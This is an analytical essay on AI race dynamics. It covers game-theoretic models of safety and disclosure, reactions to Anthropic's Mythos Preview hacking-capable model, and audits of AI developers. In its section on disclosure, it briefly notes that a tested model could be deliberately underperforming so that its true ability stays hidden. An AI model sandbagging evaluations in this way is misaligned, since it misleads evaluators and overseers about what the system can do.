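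When someone overestimates a rival, disclosure corrects the error and also reveals exactly how close the race is. The following example separates these two effects, using the Armstrong model with an enmity of 1.

In the earlier example, the follower knows whether the leader's lead is 0.2 or 0.6, but the leader doesn't. The leader should choose a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.6 only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its lead is only 0.2. Suppose the two leads are in fact equally likely.

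First, suppose the leader overestimates the follower and is 80% sure that its lead is 0.2. It chooses a safety level of 0.2 and wins every time, with an 80% chance of disaster. Next, suppose it learns that leads of 0.2 and 0.6 are equally likely, but not which one it has. It now chooses a safety level of 0.6. If its lead is 0.6, it wins with a 40% chance of disaster. If its lead is 0.2, the follower overtakes it with a safety level just under 0.4, and the chance of disaster is about 60%. Finally, suppose the leader learns its exact lead. It then sets its safety level to match.

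| What the leader knows | Risk if the lead is 0.2 | Risk if the lead is 0.6 | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| It overestimates the follower | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| It knows the correct odds | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| It knows the exact lead | 80% | 40% | 60% |

Correcting the error lowers the average risk from 80% to 50%, and revealing the exact lead raises it again to 60%. Full disclosure is therefore riskier than correcting the error alone, but safer than leaving the error in place. All of the improvement over leaving the error in place comes from races in which the rival is far behind. If the rival is close, a leader that learns the exact lead is just as reckless as before.

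The leader also has a reason to want to know its exact lead, even though knowing it makes a disaster more likely. Its chance of winning with an AI that works is 20% if it overestimates the follower, 30% if it knows the correct odds and 40% if it knows its exact lead. A government might therefore spy on a rival to find out how close the rival is, even if a rough estimate would be safer for everyone else.

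Disclosure does harm in this example if the leader underestimates the follower. A leader that sees only a 20% chance that its rival is close already chooses a safety level of 0.6, and learning the correct odds doesn't change that choice. Only learning the exact lead changes it, and this raises the average risk from 50% to 60%. Sputnik may have had a similar effect. Emery-Xu and colleagues present it as a case in which public information started a race between close rivals, but Sputnik also showed the United States that it had underestimated the Soviet Union.

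The second step doesn't always raise the risk. Suppose the lead really is 0.2 in 80% of races and much larger in the rest. A leader that knows only these odds guards against losing by choosing a safety level of 0.2, so the risk is 80%. If it learns its exact lead, it can be safer in the 20% of races where it is far ahead, and the average risk falls to 72%. The effect of disclosure therefore depends on which error the leader was making and on how often rivals really are close. The race models can help with how often rivals are close, but only evidence about real estimates can show which error leaders make.

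### When rivals can slow down together

In the Armstrong and Emery-Xu models, each team chooses only once, so it can't react to what a rival does. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that information may play a different role when rivals can make agreements and respond to each other's behaviour.

By September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and other company heads had supported the idea. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when companies that care only about profit would do this without government intervention. Each company would want to know whether its rival had really slowed down.

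The same economists studied a simpler version in July, in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two companies keep developing until they decide to stop for good. Development carries a risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits, and the risk disappears only once both have stopped. If the technology is dangerous enough, each company prefers to stop as long as the other does too. When each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop. When the news arrives late, the company that stops first loses ground while its rival continues and the risk remains. If the delay is long enough, both may keep racing until a disaster happens.

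In the paper's own example, if the unit of time is a year, racing leads to a disaster after one year on average. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive, because stopping together is worth about eight and a half times as much as racing forever. A company will therefore stop first even if there is only a small chance that its rival will find out in time. If racing led to disaster at 60% of the assumed rate, the delay would only need to exceed about 7 years. So companies that understand that racing is close to suicidal don't need very good information about each other.

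Distrust makes the effect of information less predictable, because better information can end one kind of cooperation before it makes another possible. Suppose each company thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. In the paper's example, the two could still agree to stop at the same moment if news about a rival took three years on average to arrive. If it took one year, each would prefer to keep going until it saw that the other had stopped, so neither would ever stop. If it took six months, a company would be willing to stop first, because a reasonable rival would follow soon enough.

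### Hidden models and secret progress

The September paper deals more directly with capability. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI, anywhere from a pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate below full speed. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a risk of disaster. They can avoid that risk by developing only as fast as safety research allows, but each can earn more by pulling ahead.

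A company's rival sees its progress only when the company deploys a model, some time after building it. During this lag, the company can secretly develop at full speed. If companies doing safety research develop at half of full speed and the lag is six months, the company gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it can't catch up. A company gains more from cheating when the lag is longer.

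Fudenberg and Koh show that the lag matters only at intermediate levels of risk. If the risk is too low, companies race even if they can see all of each other's work. If it is high enough, a company holds back even if its rival's work is completely hidden, because racing would put too much of its own profit at risk. In between, companies can trust each other to hold back only if the lag is no longer than a certain limit.

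Their formula gives a sense of the size of this limit. The following figures are invented. Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a company's own profits by about 65% and lowers its rival's by about 36%. Suppose also that safety research advances at half of full speed and that companies discount future profits by 10% a year. If the risk of disaster is the same whenever a company is ahead of safety research, the longest lag is:

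| Rate of disaster per year | Longest lag that allows restraint |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Restraint fails at any lag |
| 3% | 3.5 months |
| 5% | 16 months |
| 10% | 46 months |
| 25% or more | Restraint works at any lag |

In this example, a six-month lag, as with GPT-4, would rule out restraint if the risk was 3% a year but not if it was 5%. A company's opinion about the danger can therefore matter more than a few months of secrecy. In the model, both companies know the risk and agree on it, whereas real developers disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. The model also has only two companies. Restraint would probably be harder with five or six, since any of them could stop restraining itself.

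Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before they deploy a model. They suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies, such as staff from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. This is almost the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues' advice to keep capabilities private when enmity is high.

The two models disagree most clearly about ties. In the Armstrong model, rivals who know they are exactly level take no precautions, because any advantage would decide the race. In the September model, being level can be the safest position. A leader that wants to cooperate waits for its rival to catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety research does. They can do this because the race has no end. A company that advances faster gains a temporary profit, but it provokes a rival that can still respond, and a disaster would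 cost it all its future earnings.

Which model fits better depends on whether developers expect to keep competing. Companies that release new AI systems every few weeks can watch each other and respond, so the advice to be open seems more relevant to them. If developers believe the next system will give its owner a permanent lead, they expect no later rounds in which to punish cheating, and the Armstrong model fits better.

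Fudenberg and Koh's companies don't overestimate each other either, because the information they get is accurate, though late. If a company in the September model did overestimate its rival, it could wreck an agreement that both companies were keeping. In the version with hidden models, the agreement depends on each company racing as soon as it sees evidence that the other has broken it. An exaggerated report of a rival's secret model would look like such evidence. The company would start racing in response, and its rival would eventually see real proof that the company had broken the agreement.

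Overestimation could also cause trouble without any suspicion of cheating. In the September model, when progress is visible, a company that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up, and the leader waits for it. If two companies were level but each believed it was behind, both would develop at full speed. Accurate information about internal models would prevent both mistakes if the companies believed it.

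## What do rivals infer from a warning about a dangerous model?

Developers rarely disclose everything their best models can do, but they sometimes warn that a model is dangerous, and competitors can read the warning as a sign of progress. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public because of its hacking ability.

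### What Anthropic disclosed and withheld

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could fix important software before attackers had similar models. It offered up to $100 million of free use.

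The technical evidence came from Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They described flaws that maintainers had already fixed, such as a 27-year-old error that let an attacker crash computers running OpenBSD, a system known for its security. In several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 succeeded twice. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. They also reported some failures. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart but couldn't turn it into a working attack.

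Anthropic withheld the model and the details of more than 99% of the flaws, because nobody had fixed them yet. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. To partly address this, they published hashes, which are short codes calculated from documents about the undisclosed flaws. When Anthropic releases one of these documents, anyone can recalculate its hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed since April. Until then, outsiders can't tell from the hash whether the flaw is serious.

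Carlini and colleagues called their published findings "a lower bound", meaning a minimum for the number of flaws and exploits that people would find over the next few months. That number depends on how much time and computing power people use, as well as on the model. A reader could easily take the phrase to mean that Mythos Preview was stronger, or Anthropic's lead larger, than the published tests implied.

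### From "marketing" to a "cyber nuclear weapon"

Sam Altman called Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos "fear-based marketing" in an interview with the podcaster Ashlee Vance. He compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb, threatens to drop it on people and offers to sell them a shelter for $100 million, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). The $100 million was actually the value of the free use Anthropic was offering, though it planned to charge for the model afterwards. Altman was criticizing Anthropic's motives, so his remarks don't show that he thought the model was weak.

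Meanwhile, OpenAI was expanding Trusted Access for Cyber, its own access programme for defenders. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* describes the two companies' programmes as parallel attempts to give defenders a head start.

Other sceptics doubted the evidence or the alarm. The security blog Black & White Path, in *How AI Safety Model Hype Turns Anxiety Into Business*, complained of limited performance data and staged scarcity, and said the same of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber. *Security Experts Pour Cold Water On Claude Mythos Hacking Apocalypse* reports that Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, told Reuters that Mythos Preview was "a real technical advance" but that what people knew about it didn't justify the public reaction. By contrast, Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) took Anthropic's decision to hold the model back as "evidence of seriousness",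 but objected that one company was deciding whose software to protect first.

In China, few commentators openly doubted the model's abilities in the first weeks. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, which translated several of their articles, describes the mood as grudging esteem. GeekPark, a technology outlet, defended the decision not to release the model. Its sister publication Founder Park was more cynical and imagined Anthropic collecting "protection money" from companies afraid of being hacked. Wen'an, a pseudonymous security researcher, joked that if the technical post was true, half the people in internet security should jump into a river, but added that the published flaws weren't yet serious enough to empty people's payment accounts.

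The most alarmed of the early reactions ChinaTalk selected came from analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC. They worried mainly that Anthropic had excluded Chinese companies from Glasswing. Members could learn of flaws in widely used software and repair them, while Chinese banks and power companies running the same software would have to find the flaws themselves. The analysts feared that the technological gap would widen and be hard to close in the short term.

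The concern then spread. On 28 April, The Unvarnished AI Gazette's *From scepticism to concern* (2026) summarised a South China Morning Post article whose headline said that "Mythos panic is slowly starting to reach China". On 24 June, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" at a conference in Beijing. He said that the model had made finding flaws a hundred times faster and that China needed an equivalent to deter the United States, according to Shen's *Mutually assured disruption?* (2026). Zhou was then promoting his own company's supposed rival to Mythos. On 28 June, *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) described security companies and state universities building AI agents and training specialists in response.

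Officials said less in public. When a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry on 7 May about possible AI talks with the United States, it replied that it had no information, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. By August, officials privately feared that the United States could use Mythos as an offensive weapon, according to a Bloomberg report described in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that when Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned about American models in September, he did not allege that anyone had used them against China.

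Some Chinese engineers cared more about who would control advanced AI than about whether Anthropic had exaggerated. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb first. He said he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", since other companies would build the technology without him (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Liu reasoned like the physicists who feared a German bomb, but they overestimated Germany's progress, while Anthropic really was a leading developer. If Liu was wrong, it was more likely about what Anthropic would do with its power than about its capabilities.

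### Were the first estimates too high?

Early commentators made several estimates, which varied in accuracy. The first was of Mythos Preview's capabilities. In AISI's first test, it completed the whole attack on The Last Ones, a simulated company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). By May, AISI had tested a newer version, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

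So anyone who treated AISI's April score as the model's limit was soon underestimating the model. AISI also gave models little computing power on its short tasks so that it could compare them over time. AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this understates what they can do. It was therefore reasonable in this case to read a test result as a minimum, though the test couldn't show how far the model's true ability exceeded it.

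Anthropic's claims about software flaws mostly held up, but its model had overrated the severity of many of them. Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, reported that Mythos Preview had found an estimated 6,202 high- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software. Reviewers, mostly from independent security companies, had examined 1,752 of them and confirmed 90.6% as real flaws, but only 62.4% as high or critical. If the same share holds for the rest, nearly 3,900 are high or critical, which still fits the original claim of "thousands".

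The April post had made the model's judgement look better. Human experts had agreed exactly with its severity rating on 89% of a sample of 198 reports. The two samples may have contained different kinds of flaws, so the later figure doesn't prove that the earlier one was wrong. But a reader who applied the 89% figure to all the unpublished flaws would have expected about 5,500 serious ones instead of 3,900.

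Some of the evidence came from organisations that could check the flaws in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic reported both results in its update. A more thorough search can also find more flaws, so the increase is weaker evidence about the model than a test that gives every model the same task and budget.

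Estimates of Anthropic's lead over other companies were less accurate. About a week after the announcement, Goldstein wrote in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* that OpenAI was reportedly about six months behind. On 30 April, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview and that GPT-5.5 was already available to the public. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and later in 3 of 10. People who believed in a six-month lead may have judged Mythos Preview correctly but underestimated OpenAI.

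The American government's ExploitBench results in July showed that Anthropic still led in building exploits. Anthropic had supported the benchmark's development, but government testers ran it themselves. The newer Mythos Preview also did better than GPT-5.5 on the company network. These results suggest that Anthropic had a lead, but a smaller one than Goldstein reported.

IDC's analysts also overestimated how long China would need to catch up. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's ExploitBench score within four months, although Anthropic had a stronger model by then.

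It is harder to say whether people exaggerated the danger. Goldstein thought Mythos might be the most destructive cyberweapon in history. By mid-September, reports of software flaws had reached record levels, but Martin found no matching rise in attacks. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, and defenders had used the time to repair software, so the number of attacks isn't a fair test of what Mythos could do in an attacker's hands. If the warning helped prevent attacks, that could also make it look exaggerated.

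Opinion in China apparently moved towards alarm between April and August, while the tests confirmed much of what Anthropic had said. But the reports quote different people at different times, and nobody surveyed the same group before and after a test. The shift could also have had other causes, such as the American government's decision in June to cut off foreign access to Mythos. When Liu's post spread in September, commenters on Chinese technology forums still called Dario Amodei's talk of major AI risks alarmist.

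### How accurate reports can raise an estimate

A truthful announcement can make people overestimate a developer if it gives only a minimum result. Suppose a reader thinks a rival's score on some test is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so their best guess is 50. The rival then truthfully announces that it scored at least 60. The reader's best guess rises to 80, halfway between 60 and 100. If the real score is 62, the announcement has replaced an underestimate of 12 points with an overestimate of 18. The guess of 80 is still reasonable, because it would be right on average if every rival that scored at least 60 made the same announcement.

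A more suspicious reader would wonder why the rival didn't announce a higher number. A company that wants to look strong and can prove a score of 75 will announce 75, so "at least 60" probably means little more than 60. The economist Paul Milgrom made this argument about sellers in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), in which buyers assume the worst about anything a seller leaves out. The argument fails when a company has another reason to keep quiet. Anthropic couldn't describe unrepaired flaws without helping attackers, so rivals couldn't tell from its silence whether its discoveries were spectacular or ordinary.

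People also tend to overestimate what others conceal. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin had volunteers play a game in pairs. One player saw a secret number and could reveal it or stay silent. That player earned more if the other guessed high, while the other earned more by guessing accurately. Players mostly stayed silent about low numbers, but the guessers didn't allow for this enough, so they guessed too high on average after silence. The experiment wasn't about AI, and a government that fears a rival might guess even higher than volunteers playing for a few dollars.

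Observers may even treat the missing detail as proof of something stronger, as the American Air Force did with the Soviet missiles it couldn't find. Someone reasoning this way about Mythos would conclude that Anthropic must be hiding the worst flaws because it published only mild ones. Wen'an concluded more carefully that the published examples showed the model could find new flaws by itself, but not that it could rob ordinary people.

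Two readers can also draw different conclusions from the same warning because one trusts the source more. Suppose both think there is a 30% chance that a company has a model that can attack well-defended networks. An honest company would announce such a model if and only if it had one, and a company that exaggerates would announce it either way. The first reader is 90% sure that the company is honest, and the second is only 20% sure. After the announcement, the first reader should put the chance that the company has the model at 81%, and the second at only 35%.

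The announcement also makes both readers trust the company less, because a dishonest company was more likely to make it. The second reader's confidence in the company's honesty falls from 20% to 7%. If an independent tester then confirms the claim, that confidence only returns to 20%, because both an honest company and a dishonest one would have announced a real model. So the reader can accept that this warning was true and still doubt the next one.

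People can disagree about a warning without being irrational, but psychologists have found that prior beliefs also distort how people judge evidence. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed two invented studies to 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. One study found that the death penalty deterred murder, and the other found that it didn't. Each group thought the study that supported its view was better, and said it held that view more strongly after reading both.

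Later research suggests that plain factual corrections rarely harden people's beliefs in this way. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political topics with more than 10,000 people and found none that made people believe the falsehood more strongly. Both papers studied ordinary people's political beliefs, not what officials or engineers believe about a competitor's AI, where the evidence is more technical and partly secret.

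Zhang describes something similar among political analysts in Beijing. They read the same articles and posts as their American counterparts, but look for signs of a coordinated plot against China and tend to miss how sincerely some Americans hold their views. Such an analyst could read a warning about Mythos as evidence of a powerful weapon or of a sales campaign, and would take either as confirmation that Anthropic was hostile. This is an observation about a distrustful audience, not a measurement, but it suggests why better test results might show what a model can do without making rivals less afraid.

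### A warning that hints at progress

A warning can make a rival speed up even if the rival interprets it correctly. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, by Ding, builds on research about companies whose public statements reach both investors and competitors. It cites a paper by Heinle and colleagues, which found that a company's short-term earnings forecasts also reveal its long-term prospects and so attract investment by competitors. Other work on research races found the opposite effect: companies announced progress to discourage a rival. The companies in these studies did not also face the risk of an accident that could harm everyone.

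Ding's model has two laboratories. The first finishes a safety test and privately learns whether its AI model is dangerous and whether it has reached an important technical milestone. It can publish a warning only if it has real evidence of danger, so false alarms are impossible. The warning contains no performance figures. It helps defenders whether or not the first laboratory is advanced, but it also gives the second laboratory a clue that the first is advanced, because safety tests find danger more often in advanced projects.

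The second laboratory then decides whether to bring forward its own research, which Ding calls pursuit. In his numerical example, the second laboratory gains 10 units from pursuit if the first is advanced and nothing otherwise. It loses 3 units either way, or 6 if a warning has confirmed the danger, since rushing is then riskier. After a warning, pursuit is therefore worthwhile if the first laboratory is at least 60% likely to be advanced.

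Among laboratories with dangerous findings, 70% are advanced. If all of them were equally likely to publish a warning, a warning would mean a 70% chance of an advanced rival, and the second laboratory would always pursue. But being pursued lowers an advanced laboratory's payoff by 3 units and any other laboratory's by only 1, because the advanced laboratory's lead is more valuable. Each laboratory gains 4 units from warning, but checking and preparing the report takes away an amount equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12 units.

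The two laboratories' decisions depend on each other:

- If the second laboratory never pursued, every laboratory with a dangerous finding would warn whenever the report cost less than 4 units. Advanced laboratories would then send 70% of the warnings, so the second laboratory would want to pursue.
- If it always pursued, an advanced laboratory would warn only if the report cost less than 1 unit, while others would warn if it cost less than 3. Advanced laboratories would then send only 44% of the warnings, so pursuit wouldn't be worthwhile.

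The equilibrium lies between these cases. The second laboratory pursues after 61% of warnings. Among laboratories with dangerous findings, 18% of the advanced ones and 28% of the others publish a warning. Advanced laboratories then send exactly 60% of the warnings, so the second laboratory does equally well by pursuing or waiting. If two laboratories have equally alarming evidence and each would lose 3 units by reporting it, only the less advanced one warns the public.

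In Ding's model, the second laboratory never overestimates the first. It knows that advanced laboratories are more likely to stay silent, so after a warning it correctly lowers its estimated chance of facing an advanced laboratory from 70% to 60%. Sometimes it pursues a laboratory that turns out not to be advanced, but it knew there was a 40% chance of that. The model therefore explains how a warning can speed up a race without anyone misjudging a rival's capability. Better intelligence about how often warnings come from advanced laboratories wouldn't stop the pursuit, because the second laboratory's estimate is already right.

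### Rewards for warning

In this example, warnings reduce the chance of an accident only slightly. Each warning lowers it by 3 percentage points through better defences, but each pursuit raises it by 4. Pursuit follows 61% of warnings, so the average warning lowers the risk by about 0.6 points. Only about 4% of safety tests lead to a warning, so the average reduction across all tests is about 0.02 points.

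Paying laboratories to warn can increase the risk of an accident. If a larger reward raises the benefit of warning from 4 units to 7, the share of advanced laboratories that warn rises to 33%, and the share of other laboratories that do so rises to 50%. But the second laboratory now pursues after every warning, and the overall accident risk is 0.077 points higher than it would be with no warnings. The second laboratory's estimate of the sender rises only from 60% to 61%, so surveying rivals about their beliefs would reveal almost none of the effect.

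A laboratory that gets no outside reward for warning will warn only if preventing the accidents it expects is worth more to it than what it loses by reporting and being pursued. Ding proves that voluntary warnings always lower the accident risk in that case. Altman's accusation matters because Ding counts publicity as an outside reward. If Anthropic expected its warning to attract customers, it might have published even if the warning did more to speed up rivals than to protect software. This doesn't show that Anthropic did so, but it means that its willingness to warn doesn't prove the warning made people safer.

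### Reporting in confidence

Ding then lets the first laboratory report to defenders through a confidential channel that the second laboratory can't see. The channel reaches fewer defenders, so each report lowers the accident risk by 2 points instead of 3, and the laboratory gains 3.75 units instead of 4. An advanced laboratory loses 3 units if pursuit follows its public warning, so it switches to the confidential channel if the chance of pursuit is greater than about 8% (0.25 / 3).

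This limits how often the second laboratory pursues. In equilibrium, it does so after 8% of public warnings. If it pursued more often, every advanced laboratory would report in confidence and only the others would warn in public, so it would no longer gain from pursuit. At the equilibrium rate, about a third of the advanced laboratories that report do so in confidence, and all the others still warn in public.

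| | Public warnings only | Public and confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a danger | 18% | 31% |
| Other laboratories that report a danger | 28% | 33% |
| Chance that the sender of a public warning is advanced | 60% | 60% |
| Public warnings followed by pursuit | 61% | 8% |
| Change in accident risk (percentage points) | −0.024 | −0.159 |

The confidential channel reduces risk more than six times as much, partly because pursuit is rarer and partly because more laboratories report. It does not change what the second laboratory believes about the sender of a public warning.

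The exact figures depend on numbers that Ding chose for illustration, and the result also depends on the channel staying secret. A rival that learns a confidential report exists can draw much the same conclusion as it would from a public one. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with about 50 organisations, including Google and Microsoft, which develop their own AI. According to Just Security, at least one group also gained unauthorised access through one of Anthropic's vendors.

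### Does the model fit Mythos?

Ding uses the Mythos announcement to motivate his model but acknowledges that, unlike in the model, Anthropic published benchmark results along with its warning, so rivals didn't have to infer its progress from the danger alone. He also says that public records don't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. GPT-5.5 was available within about three weeks of the announcement, so OpenAI probably didn't start work on it in response.

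There is more reason to suspect that the Mythos announcement pushed Chinese companies to try to catch up. Just Security predicted in the spring that it would raise the stakes for Chinese companies trying to keep pace and give China more reason to negotiate. Zhou's speech in June supports the first prediction, and Z.ai's August model was much better at exploits than its June one. But Z.ai wanted stronger models anyway, and nobody has shown that it changed its plans because of Mythos.

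Ding also assumes that the second laboratory can still catch up. If the first laboratory's lead looked unbeatable, news of its progress would discourage the second from trying. Founder Park's article came close to calling the lead unbeatable. It argued that once the best models were no longer public, weaker companies couldn't train on the models' answers or even find out how the models worked. A Chinese company that believed this might have given up some research that Z.ai's progress later showed to be worthwhile.

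The model can also be used to ask what happens if the second laboratory does misread a warning. Suppose it forgets that advanced laboratories stay silent more often. It then thinks there is a 70% chance that each sender is advanced and always pursues. Fewer advanced laboratories dare to warn, so the true chance is only 44%. Now suppose instead that it dismisses every warning as marketing and never pursues. Every laboratory with a dangerous finding is then equally willing to warn, and the true chance is 70%. With Ding's numbers, the results are:

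| How the second laboratory reads a warning | True chance that the sender is advanced | Warnings followed by pursuit | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the silence of advanced laboratories | 44% | 100% | +0.03 |
| Judges correctly | 60% | 61% | −0.02 |
| Dismisses warnings as marketing | 70% | 0% | −0.20 |

A warning about a dangerous model helps slightly if the rival laboratory judges the sender's capabilities accurately. It does harm if the rival overestimates them, and it gives the safest result if the rival underestimates them. That safest result requires defenders to believe the warning even though the rival doesn't. If defenders also dismiss it as marketing, they won't repair their software, and the warning won't make anyone safer.

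## Which kinds of disclosure could correct a wrong estimate?

A public warning describes a danger, but rivals still have to guess how capable the model behind it is. Developers can be more specific by publishing figures, inviting auditors in or reporting to a government in confidence, and governments can test models themselves. To correct a rival's estimate, the information has to reach the people who hold that estimate, and they have to believe what they are told. It also has to cover internal models, which rivals know least about. Developers will resist disclosing information that would also help their rivals advance.

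Underestimates are easier to correct than overestimates. A developer can prove that it has an ability by using it, often without explaining how. For example, mathematicians can check OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof without seeing the model that found it. To correct an overestimate, a developer has to prove that it lacks an ability or has no stronger model in reserve. A poor test result proves neither, because the tested model could be deliberately underperforming or the developer could be withholding a stronger one.

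| Form of disclosure | Who learns from it | Does it cover internal models? | Why a foreign rival might not be convinced | What it might give the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company report | Everyone | If the company chooses | The company picks the figures | Hints about which methods work |
| Government test | Everyone, if published | Rarely | The tester may favour its own country | Little beyond scores |
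| Outside audit | Auditors, and the public in part | Yes | The company may redact evidence | Little, if the redactions are thorough |
| Confidential report | A government or chosen defenders | Yes | The rival never sees it | Nothing, unless it leaks |
| Report required by law | A regulator, and the public in part | Partly | Most of the detail stays private | Little |
| Exchange between states | The rival government | Only if both agree | The other side may leave things out | Depends on the terms |

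### Tests and company reports

A government that overestimates a released model can correct the mistake by testing it. British and American testers examined Kimi K3 a week after its release and found it much weaker at hacking than its world ranking suggested. Such tests don't depend on the rival's honesty, and the developer, Moonshot, learns little from them that it couldn't find out for itself. China's government could also test American models, and would probably trust its own results more than anything the Americans published. The American government made such testing harder in June, when it cut off foreign access to Mythos.

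Outsiders can't test an internal model without the developer's help, so they depend on what companies publish. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so a sceptical competitor can't check it.

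Company reports can still correct errors. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in December that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had usually been too high. The people who made those estimates had underestimated how efficiently Anthropic trains, but they had not necessarily overestimated the models' capabilities, since anyone could use the released ones. The correction is also good news for a Chinese company short of chips, because it now knows that a leading model takes less computing than people thought.

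An accurate report can still mislead through its wording. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a best estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR, the testing organisation, read the private version, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Someone who saw only the public version could easily have assumed 1.5 and underestimated Anthropic's pace.

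### METR's audit of Anthropic

METR had seen the private report because Anthropic had invited it to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

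Part of the evidence is public. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on the company's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included other developers' models, and suggested that the earlier figures for Anthropic's models might have been too low or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

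According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

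A redacted audit is still more convincing than a company's own report, because an outsider has seen the redacted evidence and readers know roughly what was removed. METR has also criticised Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. An official in Beijing might still not be persuaded, because they would have to trust one American organisation's account of another.

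The audit also measured how fast Anthropic was improving, not how capable its best model was. METR's main estimate implies that in six months, Anthropic's internal models would advance as much as they would have in 12 months at the old pace. Its low and high figures imply about 8 and 18 months. A competitor relying on these figures could still overestimate an internal model by a wide margin.

The audit seems to have raised many readers' estimates. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it had led many people to expect self-improving AI sooner. If they had been underestimating Anthropic, the audit corrected their estimates, but it may also have given competitors a reason to hurry.

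More audits may follow. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations long-term access to its internal systems and data, much as Fudenberg and Koh recommend. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reported that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that some of the audits would be independent and that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Audits under the accord could correct rivals' estimates only if the auditors are allowed to publish their findings about capability.

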